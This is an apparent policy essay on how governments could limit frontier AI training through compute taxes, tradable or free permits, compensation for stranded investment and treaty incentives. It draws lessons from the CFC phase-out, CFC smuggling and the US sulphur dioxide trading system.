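Even a 100 percent tax on compute might delay developers by only six months. The tax would halve the compute a developer could get for the same budget, but when compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months. To keep slowing growth, the government would have to keep raising the rate, because developers will pay more as models become more valuable.

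The same weakness makes a tax less profitable to evade than a ban. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which cost $139 million at $2 an hour. A company that hid the run from a 100 percent tax would save $139 million, while one that hid it from a ban could earn billions from a model its rivals weren't allowed to build.

The choice of what to tax also matters. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) recommends taxing tokens where customers buy them, so that a company can't escape the tax by moving its data centres abroad. This would tax the use of AI but wouldn't directly tax training. It would also reduce companies' current revenue, which a training ban would not. A tax on training alone would avoid taxing that revenue, but it would give companies a reason to label training as serving customers.

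### Free permits and compensation

Under a permit system, the government caps total computing power and companies trade shares of it. It can give the permits away, which makes the system much easier for existing companies to accept. Bornstein and Bedi argue for free permits because AI companies might otherwise move to countries without a cap.

In their model, a company computes until another unit is worth no more than its running cost plus the price of a permit. With one set of values, it uses 10 units when no permits are required and 7.1 when a permit costs as much as running the chips. The number of free permits it receives doesn't change how much it computes, because it could sell any it doesn't use. A government could therefore use free permits to compensate the companies with the most to lose without encouraging them to compute more, as long as the total number of permits stays fixed.

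However, Bornstein and Bedi's plan doesn't set a fixed total. It gives each company permits in proportion to the computing it already does, multiplied by a standard for energy efficiency, so a company that computes more would later receive more permits. The plan also covers only inference, because Bornstein and Bedi consider a cap on AI development too harsh. It would therefore restrict the services people use now but not frontier training.

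A more direct form of compensation would be cash for stranded investment, meaning equipment or contracts that lose their value because the rules change. Anthropic has $441 billion of computing contracts that it can't cancel. If a training ban made that capacity worth a quarter less, the loss would be about $110 billion. The company could also owe for electricity it no longer needed. Faivre and Cen describe a rule in Ohio that makes large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the power capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The rule protects households from paying for unused power lines, but it adds to what an operator could claim.

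If companies expect full compensation, they will build more than they otherwise would, because taxpayers carry the risk. A government could avoid this by covering only contracts signed before it announced the limit. It could also buy the idle chips instead of paying for their loss of value. A million H100s would cost about $30 billion new and less second-hand, and the government would own the chips.

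### Benefits for countries that join

Companies will resist a limit more strongly if foreign competitors can ignore it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty with a training limit of 10^24 FLOP, proposes rewards for joining and penalties for staying out. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial work, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for inspections. Countries that don't join would lose access to chips and could face import bans on their AI services.

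This could be a good deal for a country with few chips, since access to 10,000 H100s would be worth about $175 million a year at market rents. It would be much less attractive to a country that already owns millions of chips and would have to put them under outside supervision. The MIRI team would rely on such countries' trade with the United States and China to persuade them.

The import bans would protect companies inside the coalition from competitors that save money by skipping safety work and inspections. But the MIRI team expects companies outside the coalition to lobby against joining, since they could make huge profits from superintelligence without paying for the damage it might do.

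Supervised access also mostly benefits countries, while companies bear many of the losses. Some proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would create a joint international laboratory, the only place where anyone could develop models above a certain size. Members would share the results, but a company that had hoped to sell such a model would still lose those sales.

Without an agreement, countries may choose weaker measures than the world needs. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) finds that a country acting alone weighs its own costs only against its own benefits. If a country would suffer a tenth of the harm from an AI disaster, the harm it considers rises only a tenth as steeply as the world's. It may therefore prefer a tax even if a cap would be better for the world as a whole.

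### What happened with CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an encouraging precedent because it phased out CFCs, a profitable product, worldwide. CFCs were common in refrigerators and air conditioners, but they damaged the ozone layer. The treaty restricted members' trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Chemical companies also developed substitutes to sell instead.

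A large black market appeared anyway. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unfinished Business* puts illegal trade in the mid-1990s at 20,000 tonnes a year, and notes that the parties introduced a licensing system only in 1997. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, on an industry website, gives an upper estimate of 38,000 tons, or 20 percent of the legal trade.

Smuggling CFCs was very profitable. According to the Minnesota Daily, CFCs that cost less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico sold for $13 to $20 on the American black market. Buying at $2 and selling at $13 gives a premium of 550 percent. If the penalty is twice the value of the goods, smuggling at that premium is profitable until the authorities catch about 65 percent of shipments. For AI chips at a 100 percent premium, the threshold is 25 percent. American officials had seized 1.5 million pounds of CFCs in total,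 while smugglers brought in an estimated 20 million pounds in a single year.

The treaty could withstand that much smuggling because the damage depended on the total amount of CFCs. Even if a fifth leaked through, blocking the rest still helped. A ban on dangerous AI models, however, could fail because of one successful training run.

An even bigger difference is that safe substitutes may be harder to find for AI. CFCs harmed the ozone layer as a side effect, so chemists could look for a refrigerant that didn't. With AI, the ability that customers want may itself be the danger. A model that finds software flaws as well as a prohibited one may be just as useful to a hacker, however it was trained. Companies could offer specialised models, or let permitted models reason for longer, but a substitute that matched the prohibited model in every respect might have to be prohibited too.

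The CFC black market gives some idea of what to expect when customers can't use the substitutes. Millions of car air conditioners couldn't use the new refrigerants, so their owners kept buying the old ones. AI customers who need a more capable model could be in a similar position, but with much more money at stake.

### What happened with sulphur dioxide

The United States began a permit system for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, under a 1990 law. Each permit let a power plant emit one ton, and plants could trade them. Suppose two plants must each cut 10,000 tons, and cutting a ton costs one plant $100 and the other $500. If each makes its own cut, they spend $6 million in total. If the plant with the lower cost makes the whole cut and sells its spare permits to the other, the total cost is $2 million and emissions fall by the same amount.

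Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) conclude in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that the system performed well. They attribute a substantial part of its cost-effectiveness to the earlier deregulation of railways, which made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal to power plants. That was partly luck, and AI regulators can't count on similar luck.

Trading works less well for training because it matters how much compute goes into a single model. Suppose ten companies each have a permit for 10^25 FLOP. If one company buys all ten permits, it can train a model with 10^26 FLOP, much larger than any of them could have trained alone, even though total compute hasn't changed. Letting companies save permits for later years would create the same problem. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. Regulators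 could therefore allow trading in total compute only if they also capped each training run.

Permits are also less secure compensation than they seem. The sulphur dioxide market collapsed after court decisions and new regulations, which Schmalensee and Stavins take as proof that a government can take back benefits it has granted. Republican administrations had championed the system, but conservative politicians later attacked cap-and-trade itself. An AI company offered permits for accepting a limit would therefore have good reason to ask for cash instead.

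### What concessions leave behind

The case for concessions is that a strict limit has no effect if it never passes. A weak early version would cost companies little, and regulators could tighten it if the evidence of danger grew. Waiting makes a limit harder to pass, because the industry that has to accept it keeps growing. In 2023 Miotti and Wasil proposed regulating training runs above 10^21 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, a later proposal that Miotti co-wrote, set the threshold for licensing or monitoring 10,000 times higher, at 10^25, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. At least some of the increase probably reflects how large ordinary models had become.

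One objection is that each concession preserves chips and commercial interests that could later undo the limit. Suppose a training ban lets chip sales continue, and the stock of chips doubles every year. After three years, a company that started with 100,000 H100s could have 800,000. It could then complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 36 days instead of nine and a half months. If algorithms kept improving at their historical rate, each chip would be 27 times as effective by then. The company would also have three more years of revenue to spend on lobbying for repeal.

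But without any limit, the company would have the same chips and already be training on them. The concession does harm mainly if it replaces a stricter limit that the government could have passed, or if lawmakers treat the weak version as final. felipecalerof also mentions the opposite risk, that a government with the power to slow AI will use it when another measure would work better.

Some concessions give companies a reason to defend the limit. Down To Earth's *The ozone piracy* reports that smuggling hurt the makers of CFC substitutes, so they stood to gain from better enforcement. Similarly, an AI company's valuable permits would become worthless if Congress abolished the cap, and the operator of a supervised cluster would lose business if anyone could train anywhere. A tax gives no company such a reason, since all of them would be better off without it. Paying companies to hand over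 chips would cost taxpayers more at the start, but it would leave companies with the fewest chips, so one that later wanted to break the limit would have to buy them again.
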